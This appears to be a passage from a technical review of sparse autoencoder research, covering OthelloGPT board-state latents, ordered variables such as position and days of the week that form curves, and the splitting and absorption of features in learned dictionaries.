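The experimenter raised the count to 33 of 180, the figure some later work cites, by using separate encoder and decoder weights and earlier layers. The experimenter had also found a latent for a combination of squares, which was strongly active when five consecutive squares in one column all held white discs and weakly active when the run was in the next column.

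One commenter pointed to *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024), which apparently recovered every type of feature that probes had found in OthelloGPT. That is compatible with a count of 33, because recovering every type takes only a few latents of each.

The count also penalizes dictionaries that treat one state as the default. A dictionary with perfect latents for *mine* and *yours*, and *empty* as the default, would lose no information but score at most 120 of 180. The right target is therefore not 180, but the SAE in the experiment still did poorly, because it had almost no good latents for occupied states.

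### Rebuilding a board from many latents

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested separately whether a state has its own latent and whether the latents jointly reveal it, which the count of 180 does not distinguish. They trained more than 500 SAEs on OthelloGPT and as many on a chess model of the same design, which had learned from 16 million human games and made legal moves 99.8% of the time. The SAEs had 4,096 or 8,192 latents and were trained on activations from layer 6. The tests covered *mine* and *yours* on each Othello square and each of the twelve kinds of piece on each chess square, but not empty squares in either game.

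Both measures use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. A latent's precision for a state is the share of the latent's active cases in which the state holds. Its recall is the share of cases with the state in which the latent is active.

*Coverage* measures whether each state has its own latent. A latent counts as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. For each state, Karvonen and colleagues took the F1 score of the best single latent, then averaged these scores over all states.

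*Board reconstruction* combines latents in two steps. The first step uses 1,000 games to list every state for which each latent has a precision of at least 95%. The second step predicts a state in 1,000 other games whenever any latent listed for it is on, and computes the F1 score of the resulting board. A latent for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" can therefore help predict two squares, even though it misses most boards with a pawn on e4.

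For example, suppose ten latents each detect a different configuration that includes my disc on a particular square, and each is active on a separate tenth of the boards where that disc is present. Every latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 score is only 0.18. Together they identify the state perfectly. Coverage would be low and reconstruction high, which is roughly what Karvonen and colleagues found:

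| Best score | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on untrained model | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The untrained models had the same architecture as the trained ones but random weights. The poor reconstruction by SAEs on these models shows that the high scores depend on something the trained models learned. An appendix gives lower chess scores for the trained model, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, but does not explain the difference.

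The Othello coverage score is probably misleadingly low. Cao and colleagues used the same evaluation code and noticed that the code ignores the 64 *empty* states but still divides by 192, so no SAE can score above 0.667. A rough calculation suggests that the published scores have the same problem. *Mine* and *yours* each apply to about 27% of squares, so a latent that is always on has a precision of 0.27, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.42. Two thirds of that is 0.28, close to the untrained model's score of 0.27. If so, the best latent for an occupied state has an average F1 score of 0.78 in the trained model, against 0.41 in the untrained one. That is still well short of one clean latent per state, but much closer than the published score of 0.52 suggests.

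Chess has a different confound. Most pieces have not moved early in a game, so a token's position in the game record is enough to guess much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ignored pieces on their starting squares. They checked this with an SAE on the chess model's first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.01 with starting squares left out and 0.52 with them included. An SAE that encodes only token position could similarly appear to represent any variable that has a very common value, so a fair test has to leave out the cases that token position alone predicts.

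### From single squares to patterns

The 2024 comments suggested that single-square latents become rarer with depth. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, compared SAEs and linear probes at every layer and found that probe accuracy rose with depth. SAE latents best classified corner and edge squares in layer 1, and squares nearer the centre in layers 2 and 4.

Du and colleagues conclude that SAEs give more disentangled features than probes, but their comparison only weakly supports this. For the SAEs, they took the 50 best latents with an AUROC above 0.7, a much lower threshold than in the 2024 experiment. For the probes, they counted neurons whose weights had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the probe for *mine*. The two maps therefore measure different things, and neither shows how many square states have their own latent.

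Zhang provides better evidence on depth. Alongside SAEs, Zhang trained *transcoders*, sparse dictionaries that take the input to a layer's neurons and predict their output, so their latents describe what the layer computes. Both kinds had 8,192 latents per layer. Zhang then tried to predict when each latent was active with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, drawn from about 700 properties of the board and the game so far. The share of latents that a tree predicted with an F1 score above 0.99 fell at every layer:

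| Layer | Transcoder latents | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 6.8% |

A tree may test several squares, so these figures are not counts of square states. Some of the simplest latents do represent a single state. Zhang describes several as tracking "sequence does not contain position 16" or the same condition for another square. Discs never leave an Othello board, so a playable square missing from the sequence is empty, and these latents represent *empty* exactly. Latents for one player's disc on one square are rarer. Zhang's example at layer 4 is a transcoder latent for the opponent's disc on a particular square, with an F1 score of 0.959. Most latents that trees could explain at that layer needed five to ten tests.

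Zhang trained the dictionaries to preserve the network's predictions, and many different codes could do so. The fact that replacing a layer with its dictionary barely changes the accuracy of predicted moves therefore doesn't establish Zhang's claim that the unexplained latents must reflect the network's representations. The list of properties is also incomplete. More powerful classifiers with the same list failed on 13% of transcoder latents and 20% of SAE latents.

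Interventions show that a late layer can spread one state of a square across many latents. In one game, Zhang set to zero nine layer 4 transcoder latents related to the opponent's disc on one square. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. Two moves that depended on the disc should have become illegal, but their combined probability fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. For another square, Zhang had to turn off ten SAE latents. In both cases, Zhang removed *yours* without choosing between *empty* and *mine*. A dictionary of whole variables would have required that choice.

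Representing board patterns in late layers is useful for predicting legal moves. A move is legal if the square is empty and a line of the opponent's discs leads from it to one of the player's own. Singh and colleagues found neurons that detect such lines. Decision trees with at most four questions predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 with an $R^2$ above 0.7. The researchers then silenced the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, silencing the same neurons had this effect in only 0.8% of cases. The neurons are therefore specific to their patterns, although other parts of the network usually kept the move's probability from falling this far.

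### Why a state may have no latent

If a state has no latent of its own, the SAE may have lost the information, it may represent the state through a combination of latents, or the network may not use the states of single squares.

Lost information is not the main explanation for the best SAEs, which have a reconstruction score of 0.95, against 0.99 for probes. But scores varied widely with SAE design. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on layer 5 and found reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. Each design had 8,192 latents with roughly 220 active at a time, enough to represent all 64 squares. A low score does not necessarily mean that information was lost, because the method excludes latents with a precision below 95%, even if several of them together would identify a state. Fitting a linear probe to each SAE's reconstruction would test whether the information is still there.

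Evidence indicates that the network updates squares individually. Cao and colleagues compared pairs of legal moves from the same position, where one move flipped a particular disc and the other did not. Over 1,000 such pairs, the probe's readings for that disc differed by about 14 in log-odds. The network also uses this information, as *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect of editing the activations as Nanda and colleagues.

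A good probe is not enough to show that a model uses its board representation to predict moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a one-layer model whose activations contained the board in linear form, but editing it did not have the expected effect on the predicted moves. A dictionary without single-square latents might describe that model's computation correctly. In a model with four layers and one attention head, the edits worked about as well as in the full model.

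Combinations are the best remaining explanation for late layers, but they have two possible sources. The dictionary's training objective favors latents for combinations of variables that are always present, and the network has neurons that compute combinations. At layer 6 the activations contain both single squares and patterns, so a latent for several squares could come from either source. Single-square latents are more common in earlier layers even though the same objective applies at every layer, which suggests that the network is the source. This evidence is not conclusive, because other properties of the activations also change with depth.

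### Three exclusive latents per square

No published study appears to have tested whether the three states of a square get three mutually exclusive latents. Karvonen and colleagues left out *empty*, as did Cao and colleagues, who used the same evaluation. The coverage metric also uses the best latent for each state separately, so it would not show whether the latents for *mine* and *yours* are often active together. Board reconstruction can assign both states to one square, which lowers the score, but neither paper reports how often this happens.

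Cao and colleagues come closest to such a test, with probes for a different variable, the kind of rule that a move breaks. The directions for three mutually exclusive kinds of illegal move all had negative cosines with each other, which they attribute to exclusivity. But they had first subtracted the average of these three directions and the one for legal moves, and subtracting the average makes directions point away from each other on average, whatever they represent.

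A direct test would take the best latents for each square and check whether exactly one of them is active on each board. Where *empty* is the default, the test would instead check whether there are two latents that are never active together and are both inactive when the square is empty.

The earlier calculation for the L1 objective predicts which code each square should have. With three equally distant states, the most common one becomes the default once its frequency reaches about 46%, if the other two are equally common. Averaged over all squares and moves, *empty* has a frequency of about 47%. Squares next to the centre fill early, so most of them should have a latent for *empty*. Corners and edges tend to fill later, so they should have latents only for *mine* and *yours*. On a chessboard, at least half the squares are always empty, so *empty* should be the default on most squares.

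The existing results fit this pattern loosely. In the 2024 experiment, most latents for *empty* were for squares next to the centre, and the only latents that distinguished the players' discs well were for corner squares. The experimenter suggested that the SAE finds whatever is easiest to compute. Discs in corners are easy because they can't be flipped, and *empty* is easy because it depends only on whether anyone has played on the square. But that is true of every square, so it doesn't explain why the latents for *empty* were near the centre. Zhang's four examples of latents for a single empty square are also all for squares next to the centre.

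However, Zhang chose those examples by hand, and the 2024 SAE had no decoder bias, so a permanently active latent would have had to represent any default. The calculation also treats each square separately, although combinations are common in late layers. Karvonen and colleagues have released their models and SAEs, so anyone could test the prediction square by square without training anything new.

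## Token position and other ordered variables

The three states of an Othello square have no natural order, but the values of many other categorical variables do. Position 40 in a text comes just before position 41, and Monday comes just before Tuesday. Token position is still categorical, because every token has exactly one position. A one-hot code puts position 40 as far from 41 as from 400, but networks do not arrange ordered values that way.

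### Why neighbouring values have similar vectors

How often two months appear near each other in text depends only on the interval between them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that word vectors built from co-occurrence counts with this property form circles and smooth curves.

The four seasons show how this works. Let $a$ be the co-occurrence value for a season with itself, $s$ for adjacent seasons and $c$ for opposite ones, with $a > s > c$. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the matrix is

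$$M=\begin{pmatrix} a&s&c&s\\ s&a&s&c\\ c&s&a&s\\ s&c&s&a\end{pmatrix}$$

One eigenvector has the same entry for every season. The next two, $(1,0,-1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,-1)$, share the eigenvalue $a-c$ and place the seasons in order around a circle, at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. The last, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, has the eigenvalue $a-2s+c$, which is smaller because adjacent seasons co-occur more often than opposite ones ($s>c$). If they co-occurred equally often, the last three eigenvalues would be equal and the seasons would form a regular tetrahedron, the simplex for four unordered values. The smaller last eigenvalue flattens this tetrahedron toward the circle.

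*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries and recovers the circle for the twelve months. The geometry persisted when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, so it does not depend on direct co-occurrence alone. They attribute this to an underlying variable, such as the time of year, that affects many words at once. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that the cosine similarity between two activations may encode the distance between their values along such a curve.

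### How many latents an ordered variable needs

Suppose the twelve months are equally common and lie on a circle of radius 1, with the decoder bias $b$ at its centre. A dictionary with evenly spaced latents can reconstruct every month exactly as long as it has at least three of them:

| Latents | Average L1 penalty | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.67 |
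| 3 | 1.62 | 1.75 |

With six latents for the twelve months, alternate months activate the two latents on either side of them. Halving the dictionary from twelve latents to six raises the penalty by only 8% and loses no information. Twelve unordered values in a simplex span eleven dimensions, so six latents could not reconstruct them all. An ordered variable therefore has no natural number of latents. One latent per value gives the lowest penalty, but when other features also need latents, a few latents that each cover a range of values do almost as well.

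Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) also contrast discrete features with curved ones in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. In their model, the first latent assigned to a discrete feature reduces the loss on it, and further latents make no difference. When the feature was a circle, SAEs with an L1 penalty kept reducing their loss slightly by *tiling* the circle with more latents, each covering a smaller arc. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. A common curved feature could therefore take latents away from rarer features. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

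Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. When their artificial shapes also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs did not tile the shapes.

### Position latents in GPT-2

An exploratory study posted online in 2024 examined an SAE on the activations that enter GPT-2 small's first layer. Each of these activations is the sum of a learned token vector and a learned position vector. The researchers could therefore compute every possible activation by adding each token vector to each position vector, without relying on a sample of text.

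The SAE had 24,576 latents and was trained on only the first 128 positions of each text. For each latent, the researchers averaged its activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest average as its position score. Only about 50 latents had high scores. Most of these were active over a range of positions, with activation rising to a peak and then falling.

The researchers attribute the ranges to the very high cosine similarity between adjacent position vectors. Under a sparsity penalty, using 128 nearly parallel latents would have little advantage over using 50. The order of the positions is represented in how the latents' directions are arranged, which a label such as "active around position 60" leaves out even when it is accurate.

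Beyond position 128, the SAE's reconstructions were worse than random vectors of similar length. Position latents activated as if the token were much earlier in the text. Token latents also failed, and one that should activate on arrows such as "->" activated on the word fragment "leep". An unseen value of an unordered variable would at least not lie on the continuation of a curve that existing latents cover.

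### Models with rotary position encoding

The researchers cautioned that most newer models do not add position vectors. These models use rotary encoding, which takes the vectors that attention heads compare and rotates them by an angle that depends on position. The activation at the input therefore contains no information about position. The researchers also noted that SAEs for Pythia, a family of models with rotary encoding, do not seem to fail on longer texts in the same way.

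Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, compared the two kinds of encoding in image models, which divide a picture into a 14-by-14 grid of patches. They trained SAEs on four models with learned position vectors and selected the latents most specific to a row or a column, finding about 20 in each model, out of 3,840 in the main one. Most of the main model's 20 covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together they tiled the grid in order. Setting these latents to zero lowered a probe's accuracy at identifying the exact patch from 99.7% to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random latents left it at 99.1%. The method keeps only the most selective latents at each patch, so others may also encode some position information.

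Every patch has both a row and a column, and an L1 penalty favours latents for combinations when two variables are always present together. The dictionary was large enough to have a latent for each of the 196 patches, but the selected latents represented rows and columns separately. Removing the row latents left the column easy to decode, and vice versa.

Mannes and colleagues report no such latents in models with rotary encoding. That result is weak evidence by itself, because in one of these models the SAE's reconstruction distorted the spatial structure they were measuring. Editing the rotations gave clearer results. When they switched off the row rotations, a probe for the row fell to chance, but the column could still be decoded.

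Language models with rotary encoding also have position latents, but some of these rise or fall steadily with position. Among the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found some that track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. They searched for directions that rise or fall steadily with distance, so they would have missed latents that peak in the middle of the range. Gao and colleagues had seen similar ramps in GPT-2 at layer 8, where the densest latent was more active later in the text and the next densest was more active earlier. Two ramps can represent a position on a line, much as an opposite pair does, but they cannot separate neighbouring positions as sharply as a set of latents with overlapping ranges.

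### Counting characters in a line

A model may also compute an ordered variable from the text itself. In text with a fixed line width, predicting a line break requires knowing how many characters are already on the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied this count in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a dictionary of 10 million latents from a close relative of the SAE.

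Ten latents represented counts from 1 to 150. Each latent was active over a range of counts, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. About two latents were active at a time. Averaging the activations for each count gave 150 points along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A reconstruction from the ten latents followed the curve closely, with slight kinks at the latents' directions.

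Tests on the model itself support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the prediction loss when the next token was a line break but hardly affected it otherwise. Replacing the average vector for one count with the one for another changed where the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues explain why the model places the 150 counts along a curve instead of giving each its own direction or putting them all on one line. Separate directions would take up too many dimensions. On a single line, 150 distinguishable points would need vectors of very different lengths, and a linear map could only stretch or shift them. On a curve, an attention head can rotate the counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. Describing this one rotation in terms of ten latents requires listing many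 separate interactions, a burden that Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax.

The curve again shows why angles between latents are poor evidence of rivalry. The cosine between the directions for two counts is high when the counts are close, then turns negative and later positive as they get further apart.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same count in open models. In public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which both use rotary encoding, the 20 latents that varied most with the count peaked at values across almost the whole range from 0 to 149. One Llama latent peaked near 62 and one Gemma latent near 69. The 2024 caution therefore applies to the position vectors added at the input, while latents for ranges of an ordered variable also occur in newer models. The automatic descriptions of these latents often missed their connection to the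 count, so an auditor who relied on the descriptions would probably overlook them.

### Circles of days and months

Researchers who study counts know which variable they are looking for, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for multi-dimensional variables without choosing them in advance. They could do this because of tiling, in which many latents lie in the same plane and neighbouring ones have similar directions. Two latents could span the plane, but both would have to be active on most points, so the sparsity penalty favours using many.

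Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's latents into clusters by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed activations from each cluster's latents alone and plotted the results along their main directions of variation. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, one produced the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Clusters in Mistral 7B also produced circles for days and months.

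This search would miss a clean one-hot code. The values of an unordered variable have decoder directions at right angles or further apart, so clustering by similarity would put them in different groups.

Engels and colleagues' definition of a multi-dimensional feature also excludes unordered categorical variables. They count a feature as multi-dimensional only if it is irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. A one-hot code for dog breeds is reducible because its values never occur together, so the definition treats each breed as a separate feature.

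Taken literally, the definition would also split the feature for days of the week, because a line can pass through two of seven separate points on a circle and miss the other five. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how reducible a feature is. One of their measures is the largest share of points in a plane that lie close to a single line. This share is two thirds for an equilateral triangle of equally common values and two sevenths for seven points on a circle. The cluster for days scored 0.475, between the two. The difference between ordered and unordered values is therefore one of degree, especially for variables with few values.

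To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. The researchers then fitted a circle to the activations on the word for the day, moved the activation to another day's point on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

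The plane from the SAE cluster worked nearly as well as one fitted with labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the difference between the scores of the original and new answers to $-2.01$, against $-2.58$ for the fitted plane. The SAE plane was more stable across layers. At layer 6, it still reached $-2.32$, while the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months, even though it represents both in circles. This is consistent with the circles coming from word statistics, and it shows that a model can have a circle without using it for arithmetic.

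Most activations for days of the week sit at seven separate points. But in Mistral, the activation for "very late on Monday" is closer to Tuesday than the activation for "very early on Monday" is. A dictionary with one latent per day would represent these phrases as mixtures of two days, even though the days are supposed to be mutually exclusive.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

The examples so far show latents that cover ranges, but they do not show how many latents an SAE uses for one variable. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three arrangements for a curve that spans $k$ dimensions:

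- **Capture:** a fixed group of at most $k$ latents reconstructs every point. All of them are active together, and their sizes act as coordinates.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own region, and latents for different regions are almost never active together.
- **Dilution:** many redundant latents have overlapping regions, so each point activates several of them, in combinations that change along the curve.

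A one-hot code is the extreme case of shattering. It accurately describes an unordered variable with discrete values, since nothing lies between those values, but it divides a continuous curve into pieces without recording which pieces are neighbours.

Bhalla and colleagues prove a condition for capture. The *coherence* $\mu$ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. Suppose that $k$ latents span the subspace of the curve, that the SAE's reconstruction error on the curve is at most $\lambda$, and that

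$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

An ideal encoder then reconstructs the curve from those $k$ latents alone, with an error proportional to $\lambda$. Under the condition, latents outside the group can contribute only a little, because no combination of them can replace the group. The limit is $\tfrac13$ for a circle and $\tfrac1{11}$ for a six-dimensional curve like the one for character count.

Trained SAEs are far from meeting this condition. In the earlier example of twelve latents for months, neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0.87, and the opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues found have cosine similarities near $-1$. The ideal encoder also relies on step-by-step subtraction, which standard encoders don't perform.

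Another gap is that the proof allows negative coefficients. With $b$ at the centre of a circle, two non-negative latents reach only the wedge between them. Adding a third latent in the same plane breaks the condition, because among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least $\tfrac12$. Two latents can cover the circle if $b$ is outside it. For a circle of radius 1 and latents at right angles, $b$ can be at a corner of the square around the circle. The average L1 penalty is then 2, twice that of twelve latents around the centre, so the objective discourages capture even when it is possible.

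#### Changing the number of active latents

Bhalla and colleagues tested the three arrangements on artificial data with known shapes. They used eight types of shape, with six versions of each, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time.

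When few latents were active, unrelated shapes shared latents and the SAE shattered each shape. With an intermediate number, a compact group of latents spanned each shape. With many, redundant latents became active on the same points (dilution). The measure of capture was how well the best $k$ latents for a shape reconstructed it without the others.

Their main figure places the best capture near 4 active latents, which is hard to reconcile with their definition. Four shapes span about 10.5 dimensions on average, but 4 active latents leave only one for each shape, so a group of several latents for the same shape could not be active together. Their appendix reports the clearest groups of latents at about 8 to 16, which fits the definition better. Either way, the best number depends on how many variables are present and how many dimensions each one spans. A real SAE has a single setting for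 all the variables in a model, so it could capture some while shattering or diluting others.

#### Results on Llama

For a real model, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and sets of sentences that each varied one property, such as temperature, age, colour, date or political bias. Moving the activation gradually from one value to the next changed the model's output smoothly, so the curves affect what the model does. The team trained SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

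On average, reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions a curve spans. The SAEs had not captured the curves, and the researchers classify the result as dilution. Some latents for years responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others represented the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the company where much of the team works, describes one latent for cold weather at one end of the temperature curve and one for extreme heat at the other. For days of the week, each region of the space had its own strongest latent, with close to one latent per day.

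Different SAEs learned different individual latents, but their codes for any one curve were strongly aligned. This suggests that some of the instability between training runs comes from dividing the same curve at different places. An unordered variable with sharply distinct values allows less of this variation, because it has a limited number of points where a latent can be placed.

### Regrouping latents by co-activation

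If an SAE has spread a variable over many latents, an auditor can try to put them back together afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is silent. The model gives each pattern of activity $s$ a probability $p(s)$ whose logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_i h_i s_i+\sum_{i<j}s_i\,J_{ij}\,s_j.$$

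The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes how latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other given all the others, and it is zero if they are then independent. Two latents that are correlated only because both depend on a third therefore have no coupling. Given the other latents, two with a positive coupling tend to be active together, and two with a strong negative coupling tend not to be.

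Capture should give mostly positive couplings in a small group of latents, shattering should give mostly negative ones in a large group, and dilution should give a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues find the groups by clustering latents by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign, so latents with strong negative couplings are also grouped together. They then average the signs of the couplings in each group, which gives $+1$ for perfect capture and $-1$ for perfect shattering.

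For categorical variables, this is an improvement on clustering by direction, which separates rival values. It does not remove the difficulty with rare ones. For two latents considered alone, the coupling is

$$J=\tfrac14\ln\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens on which both are active and the other terms follow the same pattern. If each is active on 1% of tokens and they coincide a tenth as often as chance predicts, $J$ is about $-0.58$. But estimating $J$ relies on the same rare coincidences as plain counts do, so the method needs just as much text.

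In a comparison on Llama, couplings and conditional co-activation rates separated the latents for colours, days and temperature most clearly, while the similarity of decoder directions did not separate them. Engels and colleagues successfully clustered latents by direction, but the two results may not conflict. The comparison covered only three latents for each of three variables, and latents far apart on the same curve may have dissimilar directions, so clustering may group them only if it also includes the latents between them.

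The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied without labels to a BatchTopK SAE. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call regrouping a workaround, because latents with mixed roles make the couplings less clear. They would prefer dictionaries that learn whole groups from the start.

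The procedure may also discard the clearest categorical variables. After clustering, it keeps a group only if a few directions explain most of the variation in its codes. The variation in a one-hot code for $K$ equally common values is spread nearly equally over $K-1$ directions, so the code would probably fail this check unless $K$ is very small.

Couplings also don't show whether the values have an order. A perfectly shattered code for the seven days has the same pattern of activity as a one-hot code for seven breeds of dog. An auditor can distinguish the two by their decoder directions, because Monday's direction is similar to Tuesday's, while the breeds' directions may all be equally far apart. Grouping the seven latents nearly completes the description of the breeds. For the days, the auditor also needs to describe the circle they form, because raising Tuesday's latent without lowering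 Monday's moves the activation off the curve that the model uses.

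## Feature splitting and absorption

Many categorical variables apply only when a broader feature is present. Days of the week, for example, are alternatives only where a text mentions a day. Similarly, "dog", "cat" and "fish" are alternatives only for something that is an animal, so "animal" is called the parent feature and the three values are its children.

SAEs represent such families in two ways that can mislead a reader. In *feature splitting*, a feature that has one latent in a small dictionary has several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues, who first described this, found that a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) was replaced by separate latents for the digits and the letters. In *feature absorption*, the general latent remains but is inactive on cases where a more specific latent already includes its direction. For example, an "animal"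 latent might be active on horses and hamsters but not on dogs.

### A parent with three exclusive children

Suppose that a model represents "animal", "dog", "cat" and "fish" by four directions $a$, $d$, $c$ and $f$, each of length one and at right angles to the others. A token about a dog then has the activation $a+d$. With the decoder bias at zero, a dictionary can reconstruct it exactly in two ways:

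| Code for a dog | Active latents | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $a$ and $d$, each of size 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Merged | $(a+d)/\sqrt2$, of size $\sqrt2$ | 1.414 | 1 |

The merged code has the lowest possible L1 penalty, because its latent points straight at the activation. The same holds for cats and fish.

If every animal in the text is a dog, a cat or a fish, the three merged latents cover all cases and the parent latent disappears. If instead 40% of animal tokens are about dogs, 30% about cats and 20% about fish, and the model represents the other 10% by $a$ alone, the parent latent survives but fires only on that 10%. The average L1 penalty on animal tokens falls from 1.9 to 1.37. Every token that activates the parent latent is still about an animal, so as an animal detector it has perfect precision but only 10% recall.

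Merging does not reduce accuracy because the children never occur together. If one token could be about both a dog and a cat, with the activation $a+d+c$, the two merged latents would each add a copy of $a$. Even the best choice of latent activations would leave a squared error of $\tfrac13$, since no latent can subtract the extra $a$. Absorbing the parent therefore benefits an SAE less when the children often occur together.

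Merging also changes the angles between latents. Two merged siblings have a cosine similarity of $\tfrac12$, whereas $d$ and $c$ are orthogonal. Clustering latents by direction might therefore group merged siblings together, although it would separate the values of an ordinary one-hot code.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for the opposite collapse, in which a single parent latent replaces the children. In their model, each of $k$ active children brings its own copy of the parent direction plus a remainder of length $\alpha$ at right angles to it. With an L0 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the parent alone has a lower loss than separate children when

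$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

When two children are active, the threshold is $2\alpha^2$. When only one is active, as with exclusive children, no penalty is high enough to favor the parent latent, because both codes use one latent and only the child's is exact. A dictionary with enough latents should therefore keep one for each exclusive child however strong the penalty is, but it may lose the parent latent.

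### Why nested latents are unstable

Dorrell states the general rule that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another latent is active. This follows from the earlier condition for a local optimum, which such a pair can satisfy only if their directions are identical. Since $a$ and $d$ are at right angles, no optimal dictionary can contain both an "animal" latent along $a$ and a "dog" latent along $d$.

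The change that lowers the loss is simple. Tilt the "dog" direction slightly towards "animal", and reduce the activity of the "animal" latent on dogs to match. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, the paper that introduced the term, describe every stage of this change with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The "animal" latent has the encoder direction $a-\delta d$ and the decoder direction $a$. The "dog" latent has the encoder direction $d$ and the decoder direction $d+\delta a$. On a dog token, their activities are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

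$$(1-\delta)\,a + (d+\delta a) = a+d,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty is $2-\delta$, so more absorption always lowers it.

That proof lets the "dog" decoder direction grow longer than one, but ordinary SAEs fix its length at one. Rescaling the direction to length one raises the activity of the "dog" latent to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so the penalty becomes $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This is 1.905 for $\delta=0.1$, 1.618 for $\delta=0.5$ and 1.414 for $\delta=1$. The penalty still falls as absorption increases, but full absorption lowers it by 0.59 per dog token instead of 1.

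Dorrell regards splitting and absorption as two ways an SAE turns a hierarchy into a flat categorical variable, which the objective can keep stable. Splitting replaces the parent with a set of exclusive children. Absorption does the same but adds one more category, such as "animal, but none of the others". Because the SAE does the flattening, a split is not evidence that the network itself lacks the hierarchy.

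Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in an SAE with four latents, trained on four orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and left the two unrelated features intact. Even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent lost about a third of its activity on tokens with both. Dorrell's condition would permit separate latents in that case, so meeting it does not prevent partial absorption.

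Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. On average, 2.14 of the 12 features were active per input, but the SAE could use only 2 latents. A limit below the true number of active features mixes features even without nesting, so this result is harder to attribute to nesting than the others.

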